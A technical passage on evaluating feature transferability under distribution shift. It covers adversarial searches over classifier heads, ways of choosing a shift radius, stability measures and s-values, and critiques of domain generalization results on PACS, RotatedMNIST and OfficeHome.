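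$$M_\Gamma(S\to T)\;\ge\;R_T(h)-R_S(h)-R_T(\hat h)=2.449-0.064-1.327=1.058$$

The last term is there because the paintings were already harder than the photos before the search began, which accounts for 1.316 of the final 2.385 gap between the two losses. The exact measure subtracts the lowest target loss that any head under consideration can reach. That loss is unknown, but it can't be above 1.327, because the learned head is one of the heads considered and reaches 1.327. Subtracting 1.327 instead can make the result too small but not too large. The exact measure also adds the lowest source loss, which the bound replaces with zero.

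A tester could tighten the bound by looking for a head in the same ball with a lower target loss. This search is much easier because the loss is convex in the head's parameters. If the tester found a head with a target loss of 1.1, for example, the bound would rise to 1.285.

The found head also shows that, sampling error aside, the photos are not (0.064, 1.12)-transferable to the paintings with this featurizer. Its excess risk is at most 0.064 on photos, because the loss is never negative, and at least 2.449 − 1.327 = 1.122 on paintings. The conclusion holds even if some other heads in the ball are not near-optimal.

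Sampling error matters, because the losses and accuracies can't come from the same images. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least 0.69. If 3.89% of the photos are misclassified, the average loss must be at least 0.027, but the table lists 0.011. The losses presumably come from the training splits, which the search uses, and the accuracies from the test splits. If so, the 1.058 was measured on the same paintings that the search used, and the gap on new paintings may be smaller. The 11-point drop in accuracy is better evidence, because it comes from paintings the search did not use.

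### The other sources

The network was trained on three sources, but the published figures cover only the one with the lowest loss. The search raises the highest loss and holds down the lowest, but it doesn't limit the loss on the domains in between. The head it found may therefore have become much worse on cartoons or sketches. If so, a developer who checked those domains would have rejected it using source data alone.

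For several sources, Chen and colleagues define the near-optimal set as the classifiers with a small excess loss on every source. The ERM result proves poor transfer from photos to paintings, but it doesn't show whether the head that was found belongs to this set. It is therefore a weaker finding than poor transfer from all three sources together.

Reporting every domain's loss and accuracy would settle this. A tester could also change the objective to the target loss minus the highest source loss, so that the search has to keep the loss low on every source.

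### When the ball is too large

Zhang and colleagues search a ball in parameter space because they can't list the near-optimal heads. They justify this by showing that the loss changes at most in proportion to the change in parameters. The constant of proportionality is unknown in practice, so the tester doesn't know in advance how large the ball can be before it includes heads that perform badly on the source.

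The results below show this problem and another one. The lower bounds follow from the published losses, calculated as above. During training, RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most, Mixup blends images, and spectral decoupling (SD) penalizes confident outputs. RotatedMNIST contains handwritten digits at six angles, with the upright digits as the target.

| Model and dataset | δ | Lower bound | Target accuracy | Best source accuracy |
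|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, PACS | 0.2 | 1.06 | 74.3% → 63.3% | 96.1% → 94.9% |
| RSC, PACS | 0.1 | 1.32 | 77.8% → 63.8% | 95.8% → 93.4% |
| RSC, PACS | 0.2 | 3.08 | 77.8% → 43.5% | 95.8% → 82.6% |
| Mixup, PACS | 0.2 | 0.44 | 86.1% → 66.3% | 99.7% → 96.4% |
| SD, RotatedMNIST | 3.0 | −0.12 | 95.6% → 88.8% | 99.0% → 98.3% |

The result at δ = 0.1 is more informative than the one at δ = 0.2. At δ = 0.1, accuracy fell by 14 points on paintings and by only 2.4 on photos. At δ = 0.2, RSC looks about three times as bad as ERM, but the head found by the search also lost 13 points on photos, which a developer would notice without any target data. The δ = 0.2 result is therefore little evidence about heads that are near-optimal on the source.

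A drop in source accuracy is therefore the warning sign. Hemati and colleagues reused the search with the same setup on PACS and another image collection, but they report only the target accuracy of the heads it found, so readers can't tell whether those heads still worked on the sources. A simple precaution is to choose a source allowance ε_S beforehand and record the largest gap only among heads whose source losses stay within it.

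### When loss and accuracy disagree

The search maximizes a gap in cross-entropy, which can change a lot even when the predictions hardly change. In the SD example, the source loss rose from 0.092 to 0.937, but source accuracy fell by less than a point. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.937 corresponds to a probability of 39% for the correct digit, which is often enough to beat nine alternatives. Because the source loss rose so much, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative, even though target accuracy fell by almost 7 points.

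The opposite can also happen. Suppose a two-class model gives its chosen class a probability of 90% on every image, and is wrong on 2% of source images and 25% of target images. Doubling all the parameters of its linear head changes no prediction, but raises the 90% to 98.8%. The model is now more confident when it is wrong, so the target loss rises from 0.65 to 1.11, while the source loss falls from 0.15 to 0.10. The lower bound is 0.36, even though the model makes no additional errors.

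Loss and accuracy can rank models differently. At δ = 0.2, the bound for Mixup is less than half the bound for ERM, but Mixup's target accuracy fell by 20 points and ERM's by 11. The same δ may not be an equally severe test for both models, however. A tester who cares about errors should use the loss to guide the search and judge the result mainly by accuracy.

### When the climb stops too early

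A weak optimizer makes features look more transferable than they are. Each domain's loss is convex in the parameters of a linear head, but the gap between two domains' losses is one convex function minus another, so it can have several peaks. Suppose one parameter t can vary between −1 and 1, and moving it from its learned value of 0 changes the gap by 0.2t + t² − t³. The slope at 0 is positive, so gradient ascent increases t and stops at t = 0.75, where the gap has grown by 0.29, even though it would have grown by 1.8 at t = −1.

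Algorithm 1 always starts at the learned head, so repeated trials may reach the same local maximum. Starting some trials at random points in the ball would explore more of the ball. The number of ascent steps also matters. Zhang and colleagues report that their training method, which is built around the same ascent, needed many steps per update to compute the gap.

A tester who already uses several radii can check the search with little extra work. A larger ball contains every head in a smaller one, so the largest gap can't shrink as δ grows. If the measured gap does shrink on the images used for the search, the search failed to find the largest gap at the larger radius. If longer runs keep finding larger gaps, that also suggests the earlier runs stopped too soon.

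### When the features are at fault

With the featurizer frozen, the search can't detect failures that no head could fix. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) separates these failures from bad choices of head by comparing four error rates. The example figures here are invented.

| Error rate | Example | Increase over the row above | Cause of the increase |
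|---|---|---|---|
| Learned head on the sources | 2% | | |
| Best possible head for the target, on the target | 12% | 10 points | The features don't separate the target's classes |
| Best head for sources and target together, on the target | 15% | 3 points | No single head suits all the domains |
| Learned head on the target | 25% | 10 points | Training chose the wrong head |

The search over heads mainly concerns the last row, where a good head exists but training on source data may not find it. Features that fail with every head can still get a reassuringly small bound, as in the earlier ColoredMNIST example.

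This happens with realistic data such as Camelyon17, a set of 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, in which the model has to detect tumours. Galstyan and colleagues found that, for the models that performed well, poor separation in the features was the largest contributor to error on an unseen hospital. The size of this contribution also varied a lot between random seeds, so testing one trained network is little help in predicting how another will do.

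In another experiment, they froze a network that had learned its features from ImageNet without labels, and trained only a linear head on the tissue images. Its error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks also had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause, but it shows how much can depend on the part of the network that the search leaves fixed.

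The remedy is to fit a new linear head on some of the labelled target images and measure its error on the rest. A low error means a linear head can classify the target images from these features. A high error is harder to interpret, because the fit itself may be poor. Galstyan and colleagues used ordinary logistic regression to estimate the lowest possible error at their validation hospital as 12.3%, but one of their trained heads reached 9.7%.

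### What to report

- The radius δ, the source allowance if there is one, and the distance between the found head and the learned one.
- The optimizer, learning rate, number of steps, starting points and number of trials, with the result of every trial.
- The loss and accuracy of both heads on every domain, including the sources that were neither best nor worst.
- The lower bound, with the starting target loss that it subtracts.
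- Which images the search used, which images the reported figures come from, and how many there are in each domain.
- The target error of a head fitted to the target, measured on images left out of the fit.
- The number of separately trained networks tested, and how much their results differ.

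## Choosing the radius

If the distribution radius is too small, the search covers only shifts milder than the one the model will encounter, so a good result is falsely reassuring. A radius that is too large includes domains that could not exist, and nearly every model fails on some of those. In the sepsis data described earlier, 2.1% of visits involved sepsis. If the tester lets disease status vary and searches over subpopulations, one containing half of the visits can have a sepsis rate of up to 4.2%, which some hospital might well have. One containing a tenth of the visits can have a rate of up to 21%, and one containing a fiftieth can consist entirely of sepsis patients, which is not true of any emergency department.

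Yu and colleagues point out that no model can generalize to data entirely unlike its training data, so an evaluation has to restrict both the type and the degree of shift. There is no general rule for choosing the degree. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this choice a longstanding open problem and often the most important modelling choice in the evaluation. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes the same difficulty in choosing the set of shifts. It recommends training under several divergences and comparing the results in test environments, but this doesn't help a tester who has no data from the target.

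### A formula for a different problem

Distributionally robust optimization does have a standard formula for the radius, but it covers only sampling error. A developer has N examples from a distribution P and wants a Wasserstein ball around the sample that contains P itself with probability 1 − β. For examples with m numbers each, and N large enough, Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, gives the usual radius as

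$$\rho_N=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}$$

where c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on the tails of P. The formula assumes that future data also come from P. It therefore shrinks to zero as N grows, whereas two hospitals stay different however many patients each one records. It is also very conservative when m is large. With 20 features, halving the radius takes 2²⁰ times as many examples, or about a million times. A tester who borrows this radius will get a number with no connection to the shift that matters.

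### Stating the radius in familiar terms

The simplest way to help users choose a radius is to translate it into something they can judge, such as subpopulation size. A subpopulation that makes up a fraction α of the population corresponds to a radius of ln(1/α) in max-divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest weight. The last column below gives the highest sepsis rate the subpopulation could have if disease status is allowed to vary.

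| Subpopulation size | Max-divergence radius | Highest sepsis rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 4.2% |
| 20% | 1.61 | 10.5% |
| 10% | 2.30 | 21% |
| 2% | 3.91 | 100% |

A doctor can say which rows are plausible without knowing what a divergence is.

Only a max-divergence radius translates into a worst-case fraction of the data. At a radius of 1.61, that fraction is 20%, and a classifier with 10% average error has 50% error on it. In a KL ball with the same radius, the classifier's worst-case error is 86%. The KL ball contains many more distributions because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weights, while max-divergence takes the largest. A total variation radius of 0.1 means that replacing one in ten source examples is enough to produce the new domain. A Wasserstein radius is an average distance, which is easy to judge in units such as brightness but hard to judge in a network's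 features.

One known fact about the target can rule out radii that are too small. In the sepsis experiment, doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at the second. A subpopulation of size α can multiply a rate by at most 1/α, so it can reach 23% only if α is at most 11/23, or 48%. Any max-divergence radius below 0.74 therefore excludes the second hospital, as does any KL radius below 0.058 nats. These are lower limits, because the hospitals may differ in other ways. The worst-case subpopulation that matched the 23% rate had a size of 39%, since the search selects patients for high loss and not just for having had the test. Calculating the limits requires one figure from the target hospital, which it could report without sharing patient records.

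### Calibrating on known domains

A tester with several sources can measure how far apart they are, and assume that the next domain will lie about as far away. Zhang and colleagues computed the total variation between the label mixes of all the PACS domains:

| | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Art painting** | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| **Cartoon** | | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| **Photo** | | | 0.37 |

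Suppose the tester sets the radius to the largest distance between any two of three source domains. The search then covers a fourth domain if it lies within that distance of its nearest source.

| Held-out domain | Radius from the other three | Distance to nearest source | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 0.37 | 0.11 (photo) | Yes |
| Cartoon | 0.37 | 0.12 (art painting) | Yes |
| Photo | 0.30 | 0.11 (art painting) | Yes |
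| Sketch | 0.18 | 0.24 (cartoon) | No |

The rule fails for sketches, the most unusual domain, where a tester would most want it to work. The generous radii in the other three rows all come from pairs that include sketches. Because the rule sets a large radius when the sources include an unusual domain, a tester who has only similar sources gets no warning that a more unusual one exists.

This rule can never miss more than one domain in a collection. If it missed both sketches and photos, sketches would have to be farther from cartoons than photos are, and also closer, which is impossible. So if n sources and a target are all random draws from one pool of domains, the chance of missing the target is at most 1/(n + 1), or 25% for three sources. Lowering this bound to 5% takes 19 sources, far more than PACS has. The four PACS styles are also not random draws, since researchers picked them.

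For changes in class frequencies, choosing the wrong radius may not matter much. Moving a share ρ of the examples from the class with the lowest error rate to the class with the highest raises the overall error rate by at most ρ times the difference between the two rates. If that difference is 20 percentage points, the overall rate can rise by up to 3.6 points at a radius of 0.18 and 4.8 points at 0.24.

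More seriously, label distances ignore the images and so understate the full shift. Total variation over images and labels together is at least as large as over labels alone, and for photos and sketches it is presumably close to 1, because almost no image could belong to both. A radius calibrated on that figure would include every possible domain. Label distances therefore suit a search that reweights classes, but not one that alters images. For a search that alters images, a tester could calibrate the radius on Wasserstein distances between the domains, measured in the features of a fixed network.

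### Learning the neighbourhood from data

Some recent work builds the whole neighbourhood from several sources. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, review three existing constructions. The first is a ball around an average of the sources, which still needs a radius. The second is the overlap of balls around each source, which needs a radius for every source and prior knowledge that is hard to get. The third is the set of all mixtures of the sources, which needs no radius, so the tester cannot adjust its severity.

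Their own method, RooD-SO, treats every domain, seen or unseen, as a random draw from an unknown distribution over domains. It turns each source domain into a point by averaging mathematical features of its examples, then fits a ball around these points. Two settings control how tight the ball is. If domains are in fact drawn this way, the ball contains an unseen domain with high probability. They designed the method for decisions such as how much of a new coffee product to stock, based on sales of existing products. A tester could search the same ball while holding the model fixed. With only three sources, no method can rule out a fourth domain that lies far from all of them.

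To choose the radius, Guo trains a model on one part of the data to predict how far the true distribution will lie from an estimate of it. The method then checks how often the prediction was too small on cases set aside for calibration, and widens the radius enough to cover the chosen share of cases. This is split conformal prediction, and its guarantee holds on average over cases, provided that new cases and calibration cases are like random draws from the same source. Guo found that calibration was reliable in controlled settings, but it did not consistently give smaller radii or better decisions. Coverage also fell when the method had to extrapolate, as it would for a new hospital unlike any in the calibration data.

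Gradual change over time needs another approach because each period may supply very little data. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) treats each time step as a separate source with a single observation and constructs a neighbourhood that contains the next period's distribution with a stated probability. This would suit a hospital whose patient population changes slowly from year to year.

### Reporting stability instead

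A tester can also avoid choosing a radius by reporting stability, as Blanchet and colleagues did. Namkoong and colleagues define it with KL divergence alone, as the smallest shift that raises the average loss to a failure level y:

$$I_y=\inf_Q\big\{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P):\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ge y\big\}=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda y-\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]\big\}$$

The second form is the dual. For example, if losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the stability at failure level y is y − 1 − ln y, which is 0.31 nats for y = 2 and 0.90 nats for y = 3.

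The stability I_y contains the same information as the worst-case risk, because a model's worst-case loss stays below y as long as the radius is below I_y. Namkoong and colleagues argue that y is much easier to choose than a radius. An engineer knows roughly what error rate or financial loss is tolerable, but has no intuition for a radius in nats. They compare stability to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which was credible because an unrecorded cause would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain the data. Somebody had to judge what was unrealistic, and stability requires a similar judgement, because a stability of 0.3 is enough only if real targets differ from the source by less than that. Comparing the stability of two models doesn't require this judgement.

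### Estimating stability

The estimator replaces the expectation in the dual with an average over the test set and finds the best λ by binary search. The estimate depends heavily on the largest losses, which may be rare. If no loss in the sample reaches y, no reweighting can raise the average to y, and the estimated stability is infinite. The estimate is also too high on average, so a small test set tends to make a model look more stable than it is. This happens because −ln is convex, so noise in the average inside it raises the expected result, and choosing the best λ for the sample raises it further.

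Namkoong and colleagues work out how fast the estimation error shrinks as the number of examples n grows. Their result is simplest for losses that follow a gamma distribution, which is skewed with a long upper tail, with a shape parameter between ½ and 1. If y is less than twice the mean loss, the error shrinks like 1/√n, as usual. If y is larger, the error shrinks like n raised to the power −(mean loss)/y, ignoring logarithmic factors. When y is four times the mean loss, the power is −¼, so halving the error takes 16 times as many examples instead of four. They prove that no estimator can do better for all losses with tails of this kind. The slowdown doesn't affect error rates, because the 0-1 loss can't exceed 1.

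### The health survey experiment

Namkoong and colleagues trained three models on 2015 data from a US health survey to predict whether a person on a low income had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. They let only ten core variables change, such as employment, years of education and the number of home visits by health professionals. They set the failure level at 44% error, about three times the average. The last column below shows what the stability would be under free reweighting, where it depends only on the average error.

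| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability | Stability under free reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.64 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 | 0.240 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 | 0.234 |

LightGBM ranked slightly ahead of the other two models when the test could reweight the data freely, but last when only the core variables could change. On data from later years, up to 2018, its performance fell substantially while that of the other two stayed stable. It relied too much on the number of home visits, whose distribution had changed.

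So the test identified the worst model, even though that model had the lowest average error. The sizes of the scores were less informative. The random forest's stability score was much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, yet in later years it performed about as well as logistic regression. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too conservative for fine comparisons like this.

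Another experiment compared ways of scheduling jobs in a simulated queue. A neural network had the lowest average cost, but a simple rule was slightly more stable (0.236 against 0.225). The simple rule was also more robust under five different changes to the arrival and service rates.

### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put the same idea on a scale from 0 to 1. They look for the smallest shift that overturns a statistical finding, such as a positive average effect, and report e raised to minus its KL divergence. For the average of a quantity Z, this is

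$$s=\inf_\lambda\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big]$$

If Z is a model's loss minus the failure level y, then s = e^(−I_y). A value of s near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough to make the model fail, and 0 means that no reweighting can.

The s-value can also be read as the fraction of a population that is kept. Keeping a fraction α of the source and discarding the rest is a shift of exactly ln(1/α) nats, so an s-value of 0.6 means that the smallest damaging shift is as large as discarding 40% of the population. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning. They base this rule of thumb on their own experience and say that the threshold should depend on the shift one expects. A classifier with 10% error and a failure level of 50% has an s-value of exactly 0.6.

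They demonstrate it on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly identical regression lines. The slope is 0.5 and the p-value is 0.00217 in each, but the s-values of the slope are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. When only the distribution of the input variable can change, the first dataset's s-value drops to 0 while the second's stays at 0.63. The second dataset follows a curve, so the slope of the fitted line depends on which inputs are common. Judged by the general s-value, the slopes in the first two datasets both look somewhat unstable, but only the second is unstable when the shift is limited to the inputs.

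A tester can use these directional s-values to decide which facts to collect about a new site. Gupta and Rothenhäusler imagine a job programme with results from New York and plans for Boston. If the estimated effect is sensitive to the ages of job seekers, the researcher should find out the average age in Boston and reweight the New York data to match it, changing the data as little as possible.

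### A slope instead of a radius

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) objects that existing bounds only get worse as the neighbourhood grows, which hides what a larger radius is good for. It studies an alternative that sets a baseline loss τ and limits how fast the loss can rise above it:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\tau+k_\tau\,W(Q,P)\qquad\text{for every }Q$$

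The smallest k_τ that works is the fragility measure. It covers shifts of all sizes and allows large shifts to do more damage than small ones. It can be calculated from the earlier search by altering examples, as the lowest penalty γ at which the average of φ_γ is no more than τ. For the horse at (1, 0), φ₁ was 0.152, so if τ is set to 0.152, the fragility is 1 per unit of squared distance. The tester still has to choose τ, but τ is a loss, which is easier to judge than a radius.

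### Reporting the whole curve

When no single radius can be justified, the tester can plot the worst-case loss against the radius. Subbaswamy and colleagues plot accuracy for every subpopulation size, with confidence intervals that show where there is too little data for a precise estimate. Namkoong and colleagues plot stability for failure levels from 28% to 50% error. LightGBM is the least stable model at every level in this range, so its last place doesn't depend on the level they chose.

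Curves can also cross, and then the crossing point is the useful result. In an earlier example with equal numbers of dogs and horses, one model had 2% error on dogs and 18% on horses, and another had 11% on both. The first is better on average, but its worst-case error passes 11% at a Pearson radius of 1/64, where horses make up 56% of the animals. The buyer only needs to know whether horses could exceed 56% in the new domain, and doesn't have to choose a radius.

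It also helps to mark known shifts on the horizontal axis, such as the distances between the sources or the minimum distance implied by a hospital's testing rate. A reader can then see whether a model fails at a smaller or larger distance than shifts that have already happened.

### The scale of the classifier radius

The same classifier radius δ can be mild for one network and severe for another, even if the two make identical predictions.

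In the earlier case, a developer doubles every feature and halves the head's weights, which changes no prediction. Adding u to a class's weights now changes its score by u · 2z instead of u · z, where z is the original list of features. So, apart from the offsets, a ball of radius δ in the new network contains the same classifiers as a ball of radius 2δ in the old one.

Rescaling the earlier RSC network this way would not change its predictions. If the search found equivalent heads, though, the network's lower bound at δ = 0.1 would rise from 1.32 to about 3.08, its original value at δ = 0.2.

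Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this argument about sharpness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the parameters move a little, and many researchers took low sharpness as a sign that a model would generalize. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. Dinh and colleagues prove that this rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) adds that, in synthetic tasks, both sharp and flat models can generalize perfectly.

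One remedy is to make the radius relative to the size of the weights. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of sharpness that limits each parameter's change in proportion to its size. Halving the weights then halves the permitted changes, so the rescaling doesn't affect sharpness. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gets a similar result by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights.

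A relative radius doesn't remove the effect of confidence. For a model with no training errors, multiplying only the head's weights by a large number still drives the relative measure towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute a version that divides each image's class scores by their standard deviation.

Even with these corrections, sharpness did not predict errors well. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative, and on some shifted test sets the sharper models did better. The search over heads measures the gap between two domains' losses instead of the rise in one, so this result doesn't refute it. But it is a good reason not to treat all sensitivity to parameter changes as a sign of poor transfer.

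A better remedy is to compare models at the same rise in source loss, say 0.05. The tester runs the search at several values of δ for each model and compares the heads that produce that rise. Rescaling the features and the head together doesn't affect the comparison, because the losses depend only on the predictions. Differences in the models' confidence can still distort it, so the tester should either standardize the scores or measure the allowed rise in errors instead of loss.

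In the PACS results given earlier, RSC lost 13.2 points of source accuracy at δ = 0.2 and ERM lost only 1.2, so the two tests were not equally severe. With 334 source test photos and an error rate of about 4%, the standard error of source accuracy is 1.1 points, which suggests allowing a loss of one or two points. A developer could easily have mistaken a head within that allowance for the learned one.

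## How domain generalization methods fare

Domain generalization methods change ordinary training so that a model relies less on what is specific to each source domain. If a method succeeds, its features should transfer, and a search over nearby heads shouldn't find one that does well on a source and badly on the target. Zhang and colleagues ran this search on networks trained with ERM and up to 14 other methods. They concluded that many of the networks, including those trained with ERM, had not learned transferable features.

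Nine of the methods matter most here:

- CORAL penalizes differences between source domains in the averages and covariances of the features.
- MMD also matches features across domains, but compares their whole distributions with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are.
- DANN trains a second network to guess an image's domain from its features, and trains the featurizer to make that guess fail.
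- IRM looks for features on which a single head is the best choice for every source domain.
- VREx penalizes differences between the losses on the source domains.
- Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.
- Spectral decoupling (SD) penalizes confident outputs.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to source domains with high loss.
- RSC suppresses the features the network relies on most.

### The 2021 results

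Zhang and colleagues reported results for three image collections. The target was paintings in PACS, upright digits in RotatedMNIST, and artworks in OfficeHome, a set of 15,588 pictures of everyday objects in 65 categories. Each cell below gives target accuracy before and after the search, in per cent, followed by the change in accuracy on the best source.

| Method | PACS, δ = 0.2 | RotatedMNIST, δ = 2 | OfficeHome, δ = 0.1 |
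|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 83.1 → 80.7 (+0.3) | 95.9 → 91.8 (−0.4) | 59.8 → 56.7 (−0.3) |
| SD | 85.3 → 80.4 (−0.6) | 95.6 → 92.8 (0.0) | 64.3 → 63.5 (+0.8) |
| GroupDRO | 83.1 → 75.8 (−1.8) | 95.8 → 84.5 (−1.2) | 58.8 → 50.7 (−1.8) |
| ERM | 74.3 → 63.3 (−1.2) | 92.9 → 78.6 (−1.6) | 54.4 → 47.6 (−0.8) |
| MMD | 81.4 → 65.0 (−4.2) | 96.2 → 93.6 (−0.1) | 56.5 → 50.9 (−1.6) |
| VREx | 84.8 → 67.0 (−3.0) | 94.9 → 81.7 (−1.2) | 55.5 → 49.3 (−0.6) |
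| Mixup | 86.1 → 66.3 (−3.3) | 95.0 → 74.0 (−0.7) | 60.6 → 53.4 (−0.7) |
| RSC | 77.8 → 43.5 (−13.2) | 95.5 → 72.0 (−7.2) | |
| DANN | | 95.4 → 85.8 (−2.1) | |
| IRM | | 81.9 → 46.3 (−5.4) | |

On PACS, Mixup had the best starting score, so somebody choosing by ordinary target accuracy would have picked it, but it fell from 86.06% to 66.26%. CORAL started three points lower and only fell from 83.13% to 80.68%, which is ten more mistakes on 409 paintings.

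A method's results on one dataset did not reliably predict its results on another. MMD lost the least on RotatedMNIST (2.6 points) but lost 16.4 points on PACS. Of the methods in the table, only CORAL and SD held up well on all three datasets.

IRM's accuracy fell the most, from 81.87% to 46.29%, but its network was already poor before the search. It classified 92.2% of the best source's digits correctly, compared with at least 98% for every other method, and the search lowered that figure by 5.4 points. The result is therefore weak evidence about what IRM's features would be like after successful training.

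### How far to trust the ranking

Zhang and colleagues used one target domain per dataset, whereas the usual benchmark procedure makes each domain the target in turn. The PACS column therefore covers only paintings and doesn't show whether CORAL would also hold up on sketches.

The starting scores are also odd. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* lists DomainBed scores for six of the methods tested on PACS. ERM scores 84.7% on paintings in that list, but it started at 74.3% in the 2021 test. The six methods' DomainBed scores on paintings lie within 4.8 points of each other, while their starting scores in the test spread over 11.7. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues trained the existing methods with DomainBed's default settings, without its search over random settings. The tables also appear to describe a single trained network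 per method, and Galstyan and colleagues found that features can vary a lot from one random seed to the next, so the ERM network in the test may have been a bad one.

Keeping the worst of three trials also makes the comparison less fair, because a method with more variable trials tends to have a worse maximum even if its average is the same.

Because of these problems, comparisons of neighbouring rows mean little. The gap between CORAL and Mixup on PACS is too large to be explained by sampling error in the test images, but it could still be due to the particular networks or the radius.

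### Comparing methods at the same source loss

Equal radii need not be equally severe tests. Zhang and colleagues list several radii for some methods, so it is possible to compare heads that raised the source loss by similar amounts. These are the PACS results, with accuracy lost in percentage points:

| Method | δ | Rise in source loss | Source accuracy lost | Target accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
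| CORAL | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Mixup | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| VREx | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| GroupDRO | 0.2 | 0.040 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| VREx | 0.2 | 0.047 | 3.0 | 17.9 |
| ERM | 0.2 | 0.053 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| Mixup | 0.2 | 0.058 | 3.3 | 19.8 |
| MMD | 0.2 | 0.061 | 4.2 | 16.4 |

At δ = 0.2, Mixup lost eight times as much target accuracy as CORAL. When source loss rose by a similar amount for both (the first two rows), Mixup lost 7.1 points and CORAL lost 5.1. Mixup made 29 extra mistakes and CORAL made 21, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of CORAL's advantage on PACS therefore disappears when the two tests are about equally severe.

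CORAL's penalty may explain this. Shrinking every feature also shrinks the differences between the domains' covariances, so a network can reduce the penalty by making its features smaller. A given change to the head then affects the outputs less, which makes a search within the same radius a milder test. Measuring the size of the features would show whether this happened.

SD is better compared by source accuracy than by source loss, because it deliberately keeps the model unconfident and its source loss starts much higher. Its lead also shrinks on this measure. At δ = 0.3 it lost 2.1 points on photos and 12.0 on paintings, close to ERM's result at δ = 0.2. RSC came last at δ = 0.2 but looks less bad when compared this way. At δ = 0.1 it lost less target accuracy than VREx did at δ = 0.2 (13.9 points against 17.9), with a similar drop in source accuracy.

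The last five rows all use δ = 0.2 and have similar rises in source loss, so the original comparison was reasonably fair for those methods. ERM lost less accuracy than VREx, Mixup and MMD, but it also started lower and was still the least accurate of the five after the search, at 63.3%. The fall in accuracy is closer to what the transfer measure describes, but the final figure is more useful to a developer who only wants to know how low the target accuracy could get.

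Some of the differences between methods remain on RotatedMNIST. MMD at δ = 3.5 and Mixup at δ = 2 both raised the source loss by about 0.03. On about 2,300 test digits, MMD lost 6.7 points of target accuracy and Mixup lost 21.0.

### Does a robust head go with higher accuracy?

Hemati and colleagues list DomainBed's average PACS accuracy for nine of the ten methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on PACS. The rank correlation between that average and the accuracy retained at δ = 0.2 is zero, which means no relation. If the test measures something useful, methods that do well on it should also tend to do well on ordinary benchmarks. The two methods with the best averages are CORAL (86.2%), which lost 2.4 points in the search, and SagNet (86.3%), which trains a network to ignore image style and lost 16.9.

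For OfficeHome, the same calculation with eight methods gives a correlation of about 0.5. This is encouraging, but with so few methods, a correlation of that size often arises by chance.

The relation between a method's starting accuracy in the test and its later loss also varies by dataset. Methods that started with higher target accuracy tended to lose less on RotatedMNIST, where the rank correlation is 0.68 over 15 methods. The correlation is 0.45 on OfficeHome and 0.08 on PACS. All these figures compare methods at equal radii, so differences in feature scale may hide a relation or create one.

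The test is still useful despite the weak correlation, because a model can have high ordinary accuracy and still do badly in the search. Ordinary accuracy measures only the head that training returned, while the search covers other heads that training could have returned. But a good search result doesn't reliably predict higher accuracy.

### Training against the search

Zhang and colleagues also turned the search into a training method, called Transfer. For a featurizer g, a head with parameters θ and source domains numbered by i, it solves

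$$\min_{g,\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert\le\delta}\;\Big\{\frac1n\sum_i R_i(g,\theta)+\max_i R_i(g,\theta')-\min_i R_i(g,\theta')\Big\}$$

where R_i is the loss on source i. The first term is ordinary training. The rest is the gap between the worst and best source for a second head θ′. At each training step, the method copies the current head, runs gradient ascent on the copy to widen the gap, and then updates the featurizer and the original head to reduce the whole expression. It uses only source domains, so the target stays unseen.

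In theory, a small final value of this expression limits the target loss of every head in the ball. The guarantee covers only targets that are mixtures of the sources, and the bound includes an extra term proportional to δ, with an unknown constant.

The inner search adds a lot of computation to training. On PACS, Transfer ran for 8,000 steps with 30 ascent steps in each, or 240,000 ascent steps, although these update only the head. The other methods trained for 5,000 steps. Transfer also requires tuning the number of ascent steps, their learning rate and δ. Zhang and colleagues found that δ could be so large that the copy never reached the edge of the ball. The number and size of the steps then limit the search, and δ has no effect.

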